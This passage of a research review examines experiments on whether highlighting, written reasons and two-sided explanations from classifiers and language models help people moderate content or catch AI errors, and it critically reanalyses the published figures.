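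Keyword highlighting did about as well as full highlighting, although it came from a different classifier and didn't necessarily fit the label beside it. Workers may have used the red words to decide where to look, rather than to understand how the classifier had reached its label. If so, a more faithful explanation wouldn't have helped them much. The comparison is weak, though, because the classifier labelled about half of the comments non-toxic, and those had little or no highlighting in any version.

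#### Did readers neglect the unmarked text?

Highlighting without a label produced the clearest change in errors. The share of answers that were too low rose from 0.276 to 0.353, and the share that were too high fell from 0.179 to 0.133. In a set of 48 comments, that is about four more underestimates and two fewer overestimates.

Carton and colleagues suggest that readers focused on the words highlighted in red and neglected the rest of the comment, which sometimes contained toxicity that the classifier had missed. Such misses are common. The toxicity classifier that Dhara and Sheth studied missed 120 of 316 toxic comments, and the missed comments tended to be indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. A reader who looks only at the highlighted words would probably miss them too.

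The experiment can't confirm this explanation. If workers had skipped the unmarked text, they should have been faster, but the drop in time from 10.16 to 9.75 seconds was not statistically significant. They may instead have taken the absence of red to mean that the classifier judged the text harmless, and accepted that judgment. But then they would probably have agreed with the classifier more often, and their agreement barely changed.

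When the label was on screen, highlighting shifted the errors in the same direction, but only by about two points each way, and neither shift was significant. A flag is itself a label, so this smaller shift is a better guide to what a platform should expect.

The workers were also untrained, and they read each comment outside its conversation. Each word was either highlighted or not, with no shades and no second colour for words that lowered the score. Carton and colleagues doubt that choosing the words differently would have worked better, since all three versions failed to help, but they leave open whether a more informative display might.

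### When the classifier is better than the people

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, got what looks like the opposite result. They asked crowdworkers to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fake ones that paid writers had invented. A simple classifier based on word counts was right 87% of the time. Each version of the task had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each.

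| What workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and shaded highlighting | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting raised the accuracy of workers who saw the label by more than ten percentage points. But unaided workers were barely better than chance, so anything that made them follow the classifier more often was likely to help. Workers with highlighting agreed with the classifier on 78.7% of the reviews. If they had chosen at random which 78.7% of its labels to follow, they would have been right 71.2% of the time, slightly less than the 72.5% they achieved.

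These figures also make it possible to estimate how many mistakes the workers caught. With a again as the share of correct labels followed and b as the share of wrong labels overruled,

correct decisions: 0.87a + 0.13b = 0.725

decisions that agree with the classifier: 0.87a + 0.13(1 − b) = 0.787

The solution is a ≈ 0.79 and b ≈ 0.26, so workers followed 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones. Almost all of their success came from following a good classifier.

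Even highlighting random words raised agreement, to 73.4%. In the tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, random highlights had lowered people's stated trust in a mediocre classifier. The results may differ because most people can see that an ordinary word doesn't make a tweet offensive, but few know what gives away a fake review, so any word could look like a clue.

Accuracy figures swayed workers just as easily. Workers followed the classifier more when they were told it was about 50% accurate than when they were given no figure, even though 50% is no better than a coin toss. This effect almost disappeared when they were also told that 50% meant being correct 5 times out of 10.

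Highlighting without a label helped only slightly. Lai and Tan think that even this gain may have come from the practice round, in which a fake review had many highlighted uses of "my". One worker reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

Checking for machine-written text is more like this task than like judging toxicity, because rereading the text doesn't settle the answer. If teachers reacted as these workers did, highlighting from an accurate detector would raise their overall accuracy, but they still wouldn't correct most of the false accusations.

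### Deciding in advance when to trust the classifier

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had people write rules for when to rely on the classifier, so that they didn't have to judge every flag separately. Participants searched for a word, looked at the comments containing it and the classifier's labels for them, and decided whether those labels were reliable. Each resulting rule had the form "if a comment contains this word and the classifier calls it toxic, report it". A comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules, which reported every comment containing the word.

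The 240 participants were crowdworkers, not moderators. Half worked with comments from Wikipedia, the site whose comments the classifier had been trained on, and half with comments from Reddit. The classifier's F1 was about 0.8 on Wikipedia and 0.6 on Reddit. Even with a very strict threshold, its precision on Reddit reached only 0.58, meaning it made about two wrong reports for every three correct ones.

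On both sites, the participants' rules had higher precision than the classifier alone. On Wikipedia, they also beat ordinary keyword rules. A word such as "you" would be useless as a keyword, but it worked well as a condition for trusting the classifier, which was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. On Reddit, where the classifier was weaker, the participants' rules were no better than keyword rules.

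Some participants saw explanations as well as labels. One group saw highlighting in the comments that the classifier labeled toxic. Another group saw the highlighting and a list of the 15 words that the classifier highlighted most often. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved the rules. On Reddit, participants with the list wrote less precise sets of rules than participants who saw only labels. But they wrote more rules per minute, and many of their rules used words from the list. As in the experiment by Carton and colleagues, the explanations saved time without making people more accurate.

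Lai and colleagues suspect that the list drew people towards common swear words, which also appear in many harmless Reddit comments. The swear word they give as an example can't explain the result, because 58.6% of participants chose it both with the list and with labels alone. Other words on the list may explain it.

Moderators might write better rules than these participants, who spent only about ten minutes on the task. Moderators know their communities, have records of past decisions, and can revise a rule that works badly. They may also be less patient with errors. When Lai and colleagues tried a version of the classifier on a real Reddit community, its moderators asked them to turn it off because of its false positives.

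### Effects on reviewers from the targeted group

Explanations can affect how reviewers feel as well as what they decide. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 people, roughly half of them Asian, to check 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, six of them wrongly. One group saw only the tweets, another also saw LIME highlighting, and a third also saw counterfactuals, which were edited versions of the tweets that the classifier would not have flagged.

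Before and after the task, participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and fear, on five-point scales. The total rose by an average of 3.42 points without explanations and 1.70 with highlighting. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlighting lets people glance at the worst words without reading the whole sentence. If they are right, the smaller rise has the same cause as the omissions that Carton and colleagues describe, which is that people read less of the post.

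Counterfactuals raised discomfort by 4.11 points among Asian participants and 1.74 among the others. Asian participants also finished the 12 tweets faster, in 257 seconds compared with 349 for the others. A platform that wanted to save money would therefore have a reason to assign this material to the people it distresses most.

Some of the edited tweets were still abusive. In one case, deleting a hashtag was enough to get a tweet mocking Chinese people past the classifier. A moderator could conclude that the rest of the tweet was acceptable. Agreement with biased statements about Asian people and countries also rose slightly more among people who saw counterfactuals than among people who saw no explanation.

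These findings are tentative. The p-values for the differences in discomfort and agreement were between 0.02 and 0.05, and the researchers made many comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also wrote the counterfactuals by hand, because the ones language models generated were poor.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues report that highlighting led to significantly better decisions than counterfactuals, with an effect of 0.34 standard deviations. But the reported averages, 47.6% and 46.5%, differ by only about 0.10 standard deviations, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Neither group did well, since someone who accepted all 12 flags would have scored 50%.

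### Showing similar cases instead of words

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of explaining a classifier's labels, highlighting words and showing similar past cases. Thirteen people read short online biographies and guessed whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. They first judged 16 biographies alone, then judged the same 16 while thinking aloud, with the classifier's label and an explanation. Like Carton and colleagues, the researchers chose a sample with many classifier errors, six in the 16 biographies.

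For half of the biographies, LIME highlighted up to ten words. For the other half, participants saw the two most similar biographies from the training data, each with the classifier's label and the person's actual profession.

Participants were right 60.0% of the time on their own, 64.4% with highlighting and 71.2% with similar cases. The improvement with highlighting was not statistically significant. The classifier scored 62.5%, so people with similar cases did better than either people or the classifier alone. Another 13 people predicted incomes from tables of personal details, and similar cases helped them about as much.

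Highlighting did worst when a participant's first answer was right and the classifier was wrong. Participants kept their answer in 7 of 17 such cases with highlighting, compared with 15 of 20 with similar biographies. In four of the ten highlighting cases where they gave up a right answer, they followed the classifier even though they disagreed with the highlighted words.

Similar cases can warn people that a label is unreliable. In ten of the biography judgments, the classifier had mislabelled both similar biographies. It was also wrong about the new biography every time, but participants judged nine of the ten correctly. Highlighting gave no such clear warning, and it changed how people read. One participant said the colours led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. This supports Carton and colleagues' suggestion that highlighting draws attention away from the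 rest of the text.

Participants' preferences poorly predicted what helped them. Across both tasks, 11 people preferred highlighting and 10 preferred similar cases, but 7 of the 11 who preferred highlighting had been more accurate with similar cases.

The study was small, and most participants had a lot of experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues also had no group that saw a label without an explanation, so the label may have caused some of the harm they attribute to highlighting. The comparison between highlighting and similar cases doesn't have this problem, but it slightly favors similar cases because the similar biographies came with correct answers. On a platform, those answers would be earlier reviewers' decisions, which may be wrong.

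In Lai and Tan's experiment, showing workers similar reviews helped slightly less than highlighting words. The examples were always one genuine review and one fake one, so workers could not tell from them how the classifier had done on similar texts.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The classifiers in these experiments are at least three years old, and nobody appears to have repeated Carton and colleagues' experiment with human participants and a current classifier. Recent research has more often tested written explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which had 308 participants, these explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

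In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) reused Chen and colleagues' income task with language models in place of people, to see whether models such as GPT-5.5 would rank explanations in the same order as the human participants had. They expect such simulations to supplement tests on people, not replace them.

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment on people. Each of its 232 participants read 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot and judged whether most annotators had found each one toxic. Participants always saw a first verdict, which came from annotators in one demographic group rather than a classifier. For some conversations, they also saw cues written by a language model trained to point out what the first verdict had missed.

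During training, a cue earned a reward only if it made a better decision possible:

value of a cue = best possible accuracy with the verdict and the cue − best possible accuracy with the verdict alone

A cue has no value if it only repeats what the label already reflects. Highlighting marks the words that have already counted towards the label.

Participants were right 60.9% of the time with these cues and 49.8% with the first verdict alone. Cues from another method, which ignored the first verdict, didn't help (48.0%). The label from a model trained to predict the answer directly didn't help either (48.2%), although by the researchers' calculations it carried the most useful information. People evidently didn't follow it often enough to benefit.

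A platform could try the same approach with flags by training a model on those that reviewers had overturned, so that it points out what the classifier tends to miss. But a cue's value depends on the errors of the system it supplements, so if the platform changed its classifier, it would have to check whether the cues still helped and perhaps retrain the model.

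## Experiments on catching errors with written reasons

Highlighting can only mark words that are already in the post, and in the experiment by Carton and colleagues it didn't help people notice the classifier's mistakes. A written reason can also state what the words imply. For example, a post that tells a woman to let one of the boys carry a box because it is too heavy for her contains no insulting words, but a written reason can point out the assumption that women are weak. However, a written reason can also wrongly describe a harmless post as insulting, and the reader may believe it.

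### Spelling out what a post implies

For *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had 454 crowdworkers act as moderators. Everyone saw the same 30 short social media posts and chose one of four actions for each, from allowing the post to blocking it for all users. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic, often because they contained swearing.

One group of participants saw only the posts, and another also saw which group each post targeted. The other two saw free-text explanations that named the target and spelled out the stereotype. The explanation for a harmless post named no target and said, for instance, that the post used profanity without prejudice. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, wrote the explanations for one of these two groups, and two of the researchers wrote them for the other.

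| What participants saw with the post | Subtly toxic posts | Harmless posts that looked toxic | Easy posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Name of the targeted group | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Researchers' explanation | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 points on posts that only looked toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts but lowered it by 2.1 points on the others. The paper's abstract mentions only the gain. Overall, people who read GPT-3.5's explanations were no more accurate than people who read no explanation.

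The researchers knew the right answers when they wrote their explanations, but a classifier would not. An explanation that gives no target also reveals that the post is harmless. Part of the 7-point gain may therefore come from learning the label rather than from understanding the post better. Still, participants didn't simply copy the label. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the four actions to two, toxic or not, participants with the researchers' explanations were right about subtly toxic posts only 64.1% of the time, although all of those explanations were correct.

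GPT-3.5 misread four of the ten subtly toxic posts. One was a joke that in Alabama, a dating site and a family history site are the same website. The joke implies that people there marry their relatives, but GPT-3.5's explanation described it as a joke about two unrelated websites. Of the participants who saw this explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. GPT-3.5 identified the stereotype in a post that denied a transgender woman's gender, and correct decisions rose from 39.7% without the explanation to 60.2% with it.

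Participants didn't seem to notice the difference in quality. About 77% of those given GPT-3.5's explanations and 78% of those given the researchers' said the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes.

Zhang and colleagues picked the posts by hand from those that another classifier had got wrong. They removed posts with doubtful labels and kept 20 that they considered hard but unambiguous. The hard posts that moderators see may be ambiguous. Each set had only ten posts, so a 20-point change on one post moves the set's average by two points, which is nearly the whole gain from GPT-3.5's explanations. No kind of explanation helped with easy posts, so the benefit on a real platform would depend on how many subtle posts reach the reviewers.

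The answers counted as correct also reflected the researchers' definition of toxicity. Strongly liberal participants were right 67.3% of the time and strongly conservative participants 54.9%, a much larger gap than any explanation produced.

Explanations raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15, which adds more than an hour over a thousand posts. Reading accounts for only some of this, because people who saw only the one or two words naming the targeted group slowed down by about the same amount. They were also more likely to find the task mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations), and their accuracy didn't improve. Seeing a group's name apparently made them look for a stereotype without knowing which one.

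GPT-3.5 is now old, and Zhang and colleagues noted in 2023 that its successor, GPT-4, had already explained eight of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly. Better models produce fewer wrong explanations, but the Alabama joke shows how much damage one wrong explanation can do.

### Persuasive reasons for the wrong label

GPT-3.5 produced wrong explanations by accident in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) generated them deliberately for *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. They took 100 tweets, half labelled hateful and half labelled normal by most of the original annotators, and had GPT-3 explain both why each tweet was hateful and why it was not.

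In one of the tweets, a user told someone to ban the Nazis before worrying about the user's own tweets. GPT-3 generated an explanation that the tweet was hateful because it played down the severity of Nazi ideology. Two of the three people who read that explanation rated the tweet as hateful, compared with one of the three who saw the tweet alone.

The study had 2,400 respondents, three for each combination of tweet and explanation. They rated how hateful the tweet was on a scale from 1 to 5. Some explanations were short and direct, while others went through the tweet step by step.

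| Explanation shown | Average rating of "normal" tweets | Average rating of "hateful" tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short, why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short, why it is not | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Short, both | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, why it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step by step, why it is not | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Step by step, both | 3.13 | 4.11 |

A short explanation for the wrong label moved the average rating by 0.48 points on normal tweets and by 0.39 on hateful ones. Both changes were statistically significant. Step-by-step explanations for the wrong label moved ratings much less, possibly because readers have more chances to notice a weak point in a longer argument.

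An explanation's perceived persuasiveness was a poor predictor of its influence. The short arguments that hateful tweets were harmless scored only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness, yet they lowered respondents' ratings of the tweets. The step-by-step versions scored higher, at 2.79, but had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-3's explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when most of the three people who saw the explanation gave it a different label from most of the three who saw the tweet alone. Different people will disagree about some borderline tweets even without an explanation, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how often. The unaided labels were also not necessarily right, since people without explanations gave the "normal" tweets an average rating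 above the midpoint of the scale. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence that the explanations swayed people.

Showing the two opposing explanations together left the average ratings almost unchanged. With the short versions, many tweets still changed label, but changes in opposite directions roughly cancelled out in the average. The longer pairs produced fewer label changes, but they averaged 173 words, far longer than the tweets. Some ran past the end of a phone screen, and 69 of the 300 people who received the longer pairs never scrolled down, so they may have read only the case for "hateful", which came first. Label changes became even rarer when Wang and colleagues excluded those 69, although people who scroll to the end may be more careful anyway.

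Professional experience gives some protection against wrong advice, but perhaps less when the advice comes with written reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with crowdworkers on decisions about teaching. Wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as a bare label, with highlighting or with written reasoning. When a wrong suggestion came as a bare label, crowdworkers made the wrong decision in 75.5% of cases and tutors in 66.0%. Tutors also did better with highlighting. With written reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly.

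### The idea behind two-sided explanations

Most explanations defend one answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this "recommend and defend" and contrasts it with "evaluative AI", which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed. An evaluative system presents evidence for and against the possible answers and leaves the choice to the person. Miller argues that people are then less likely to fixate on one answer and can decide which possibilities to explore.

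Clinicians already draw up lists of supporting and contradictory evidence. When Guo and colleagues showed two physicians a tool that picks out what an earlier diagnosis had missed, both thought it could help with these lists. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose that several models with different sources and styles of reasoning debate the options under formal rules for weighing their arguments.

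### Reporting illegal posts with a single recommendation or a two-sided explanation

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested two-sided explanations on the task of reporting illegal content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report such content, and a report must explain why the content is illegal. Few users know enough law to do this well.

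The 450 participants, all living in Germany, scrolled through an imitation social media feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal. To report a post, they had to choose the legal provision it broke. The form copied the one Facebook uses in Germany, which lists more than 20 options. They also had to mark the evidence, write their reasons and recommend an action, such as removing the post.

The researchers divided participants into three groups of 150. The first group had no help. The second saw a single recommendation, with one provision highlighted and a short rationale. The third saw no recommendation but could read arguments for and against different provisions.

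Each participant's two illegal posts involved the same offence, which was the use of banned symbols, incitement to crime, incitement to hatred or the illegal sale of medicines. The assistant was right about one post. For the other, Sekwenz and colleagues had deliberately made it wrong in one of three ways. If the post was incitement to hatred, for example, the assistant might favour:

- a near miss, such as incitement to crime
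- a related but overbroad provision, such as insult
- an irrelevant provision, such as data forgery.

The error pointed to the same wrong provision in both assisted groups. The two-sided explanation was biased towards this provision without recommending it. It gave stronger supporting arguments for it than for the other provisions, many of which had only weak or placeholder text.

| Provision the assistant favoured | Accuracy with a single recommendation | Accuracy with a two-sided explanation |
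|---|---|---|
| The right one | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| A wrong one (all three kinds) | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Near miss (estimate) | 23% | 76% |
| Overbroad (estimate) | 44% | 78% |
| Irrelevant (estimate) | 75% | 70% |

The three estimates come from the published odds ratios and ignore differences between the offences, so they are only approximate.

People with two-sided explanations were right 28 percentage points more often when the assistant was wrong, and 4.7 points less often when it was right. The second difference was not statistically significant, but the result did not rule out a real loss of five points.

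Near-miss suggestions did the most harm. About three quarters of people who received one as a single recommendation ended up choosing the wrong provision. Irrelevant suggestions did little harm, presumably because people can easily see that a racist post has nothing to do with forging data. The paper states that two-sided explanations had an advantage for every kind of error, but its odds ratios imply an advantage only for errors that people would otherwise have found believable, and none for irrelevant suggestions.

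Two-sided explanations also made the remaining mistakes less serious. Sekwenz and colleagues scored each choice from 0 for the right provision to 3 for an irrelevant one, and choices made with two-sided explanations were significantly closer to the right provision. A report filed under a neighbouring provision is more likely to reach someone who can deal with it than one filed under an irrelevant provision.

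#### The missing comparison with unaided users

One of the two assisted groups had a highlighted recommendation, while the other had opposing arguments and no recommendation. The 28-point gap could come from the arguments, the absence of a recommendation, or both.

An accuracy figure for the unaided group, which had neither, would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't give one. If unaided people chose the right provision about 74% of the time, the two-sided explanations may only have avoided the harm done by a wrong recommendation. If they did so only 50% of the time, the arguments helped a great deal, even though they leaned toward the wrong provision.

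The paper also omits the answers to its trust questions, which covered whether participants felt in control, whether they could easily override the assistant, and whether they had just followed its suggestions. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence on accuracy but none on whether people trusted one assistant more than the other.

#### What the reports said and asked for

Better choices did not lead to better written reasons. Two trained raters scored participants' reasons on four qualities, including how many of the required legal elements they covered. Unaided participants scored slightly lower than those with a single recommendation on all four qualities, by 0.05 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and none of the differences was statistically significant. These results do not support the abstract's claim that a single recommendation can make written reasons worse than they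 would be without help. Two-sided explanations made no significant difference to the scores either.

Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that their form may have hidden an effect by prompting everyone to address the legal elements. Another possibility is that arguments help people choose a provision but don't help them write a case for it.

Two-sided explanations also did not make people more restrained. When the assistant favoured an overbroad provision, 44 of the 48 people who saw two-sided explanations asked for a severe measure such as removal or suspension, compared with 44 of the 54 who saw a single recommendation. The difference was not statistically significant. The paper calls these requests over-removal, but the posts were illegal, so removing them was often reasonable.

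All the decisions analysed were about which law an illegal post broke, and the researchers excluded people who reported any of the ten harmless posts. Moderators more often have to deal with acceptable posts that have been flagged, and this experiment doesn't show whether two-sided explanations would help them clear those posts.

#### How accurate the assistant has to be

A platform choosing between the two designs would need to know how often its own assistant is right. Let p be that share. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would be

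single recommendation: 0.867p + 0.460(1 − p)

two-sided explanation: 0.820p + 0.740(1 − p)

In the experiment, the assistant was right half the time (p = 0.5), and the averages were 66% with a single recommendation and 78% with two-sided explanations. The two averages would be equal at a p of about 0.86. With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, the average would be 85% with a single recommendation and 82% with two-sided explanations.

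The break-even point is rough because it depends on the 4.7-point difference, which may be due to chance. It also assumes a mix of errors like the one the researchers created. If a good assistant's remaining errors are mostly near misses, as seems likely, the single recommendation would do worse than calculated. People might also check recommendations less carefully after months of seeing correct ones.

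#### The cost in time

When the assistant was correct, the median time per report was 204 seconds with the single recommendation and 236 seconds with the two-sided explanation. The difference of 32 seconds is an increase of about 16%, or nearly nine hours over a thousand reports. The statistical evidence for the delay is borderline. One test gave a p-value of 0.064, and another, which checked only for a slowdown, gave 0.0498.

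Half a minute may not bother someone who files one report, but it would matter much more to a moderator who spends 10 or 15 seconds on a post. Most people would need more than 15 seconds just to read one of the 173-word pairs that Wang and colleagues used.

### Two-sided explanations when the answer stays on the screen

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared explanations while keeping the recommendation in place. The task was question answering rather than text flagging. Participants judged whether a language model had correctly answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. All had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem.

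Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the reasoning text that the model, DeepSeek R1, had generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of that text. Another model wrote explanations for the last two groups, arguing for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other.

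| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

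One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. People rated these arguments the most helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards. People accepted wrong answers least often when given two-sided explanations.

In Palod and colleagues' results, summaries raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though by less than two-sided explanations did. The full reasoning text led to the same accuracy as two-sided explanations and did not increase acceptance of wrong answers. These results don't quite support their conclusion that only two-sided explanations truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

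The differences are also small given that each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. If two-sided explanations had no effect, a gap of at least 7 points from the answer-only group would still occur by chance about three times in ten. A gap of at least 11 points, the difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations, would occur by chance about one time in eight. The effect is in the same direction as in the German experiment but far smaller than the 28 points found there. One possible reason is that people still saw the model's answer and were anchored by it. If so, much of the effect in the German experiment may have come from removing the recommendation.

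The benefit also seemed to depend on what participants already knew. Among those who thought they could solve a problem given enough time, accuracy was 64.0% with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they already knew the answer, accuracy was 61.5% with two-sided explanations and 80.0% with the answer alone. These subgroups are too small to be conclusive, but an experienced moderator may gain little from an explanation when reviewing a familiar kind of post.

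### When a written reason helps

The clearest successes in these experiments have something in common. The explanation told people something relevant that they had missed, and they could check it against the text in front of them. Someone who reads that the Alabama joke is about incest can look at the joke again and see it. The cues that Guo and colleagues tested on toxic conversations worked in a similar way, by pointing out what an earlier verdict had overlooked. (Why checking matters so much is a separate question, with its own theory.)

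One-sided reasons seem to help and harm less when people can easily check the evidence themselves. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to check eight factual claims with the help of a language model that was wrong about half of them. Participants could open two documents containing the evidence with one click on the same screen. Some also saw a written explanation of the model's verdict, some saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict and a percentage for the model's certainty.

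People followed wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they saw an explanation of the uncertainty, and 35.5% when they saw neither. The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often people followed the model, whether it was right or wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence documents protected people from being persuaded by wrong verdicts. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because every participant had the documents.

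Participants read less when they had an explanation. They opened all the evidence 83% of the time without one, and 55% to 57% of the time with either kind. Highlighting may have similarly drawn readers away from the rest of a comment. Opening less of the evidence did no measurable harm in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations summarised the documents well enough. But a moderator who read the explanation and skipped the conversation around a post could miss the context that made it acceptable.

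The same study gives conflicting evidence on how trust relates to reliance. Across all participants, those who reported more trust followed the model more often, with a correlation of 0.43. But the paper also reports a negative correlation within each of its three groups. Both could be true only if the groups differed greatly in trust and reliance. The researchers found no such differences, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

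A platform could limit the delay from two-sided explanations by showing them only for difficult cases. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest doing so when the model has low confidence, when several provisions seem likely, or when the user disagrees with the model. If one report in ten qualified, the average delay would be about three seconds instead of 32. But a model may be confident about a near miss, the kind of error for which people most need the other side of the argument. A user who accepts the near miss also won't trigger the explanation by disagreeing.

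## Studies of working moderators and of people whose posts were flagged

Most participants in the error-detection experiments were crowdworkers, who had only just learned the rules they were applying. Professional moderators know their policy by heart and may have little use for a reminder of it. People whose posts are flagged usually learn of the flag only after the platform has acted on it, if at all.

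### Tagged posts at Snapchat

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged whether 2,400 English posts broke the policy, viewing 800 on each of three screens. One screen showed only the post. Another added the policy paragraph that the post supposedly broke. The third gave a structured explanation. For a post calling immigrants parasites, it would tag "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison.

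The posts came from PLEAD, a public research collection, and people had written the tags. The study used no classifier because the researchers wanted to know how useful correct explanations would be, and the best tagging model in the literature had an F1 of only 53 out of 100. They deliberately included some errors. In each set of 800 posts, 80% broke the policy and had the right explanation, 10% broke the policy but had a wrong explanation, and 10% were acceptable but presented as violations. One acceptable post quoted an insult to women in order to reject it, and the researchers deleted the tag that marked the rejection to create a believable error.

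| Out of 25 moderators, compared with the post alone | Policy paragraph | Tagged post |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Significantly faster | 5 | 9 |
| No significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Significantly slower | 7 | 3 |
| Said they used the explanation consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Said they used it only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Said they ignored it | 3 | 2 |
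| Preferred this kind | 2 | 21 |

Moderators spent 18.14 seconds on an average post, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time, or about 22 minutes over a thousand posts. The policy paragraph saved no time. Based on the published standard error, the tags saved between 0.7 and 2.0 seconds per post, but that range is probably too narrow because the statistical model assumed that tags changed every moderator's speed by the same amount. The model did give each moderator a separate baseline speed, but the table suggests that the effect of the tags also varied between moderators.

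The order of the screens also affected the results. Of the nine moderators who saw the tagged posts first, three were slower with tags and two were faster. Of the other 16, none was slower and seven were faster. Calabrese and colleagues think everyone needed time to get used to the posts, which nearly half the moderators said were unlike the ones they normally review. Discarding the first 20 posts from each set evidently didn't remove this effect. The effect should largely cancel out in the average, because each screen came first for eight or nine moderators. But the counts of faster and slower moderators partly reflect which screen each person saw first, so they can't be used to tell which kinds of people benefit from tags.

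#### Did the tags help moderators catch wrong flags?

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy. Calabrese and colleagues also checked accuracy on acceptable posts separately, which few studies of professionals have done to test error detection. The moderators made about 2,000 decisions on these posts with each screen, enough to detect a change of roughly four percentage points, assuming the decisions were independent. Tags therefore probably had little effect on how many wrong flags the moderators caught. Wrong tags on violating posts also did not lead to significantly more mistakes, whereas GPT-3.5's wrong explanations had misled many crowdworkers in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

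Overall accuracy is less informative than it seems. Without explanations, individual moderators scored between 73% and 92%, but upholding every flag would have scored 90%. Some moderators may also have been right where the answer key was wrong. The key came from crowdsourced annotations that the researchers adapted to Snapchat's policy, whereas platforms normally treat their moderators' decisions as the standard.

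Twenty-one of the 25 moderators preferred tags, the only explanations that saved time. Preferences matched performance less well in several of the experiments on crowdworkers and students. But the survey covered preference and use, not trust. Some moderators complained about inaccurate tags, and some said they still had to read the whole post for context. They also said that slang, unfamiliar symbols and missing cultural background are the most common reasons they are unsure in their normal work. A tag can mark a slang word as a target without explaining its meaning, so Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free-text explanations for complex posts, which might improve accuracy but not speed.

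The time a platform would save depends on its tagging model. In the experiment, one post in five had a wrong explanation, and moderators knew the researchers were timing them. If the tags were wrong half the time, moderators might stop looking at them, just as most stopped looking at the policy paragraph except when they were in doubt.

#### Five moderators in their own queue

In *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025) studied volunteer Reddit moderators in their usual workspace, but with posts to reward instead of remove. They built a browser extension that adds AI predictions to the moderators' queue, estimating how well a community will receive a contribution. Five moderators used the extension, four of whom had between 6 and 14 years of experience.

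The moderators combined the tool's predictions with the reactions a post had actually received and with their own judgment. They used mismatches between predicted and actual reactions to find good posts that others had overlooked. They also used the tool for punitive work, which it was not meant for.

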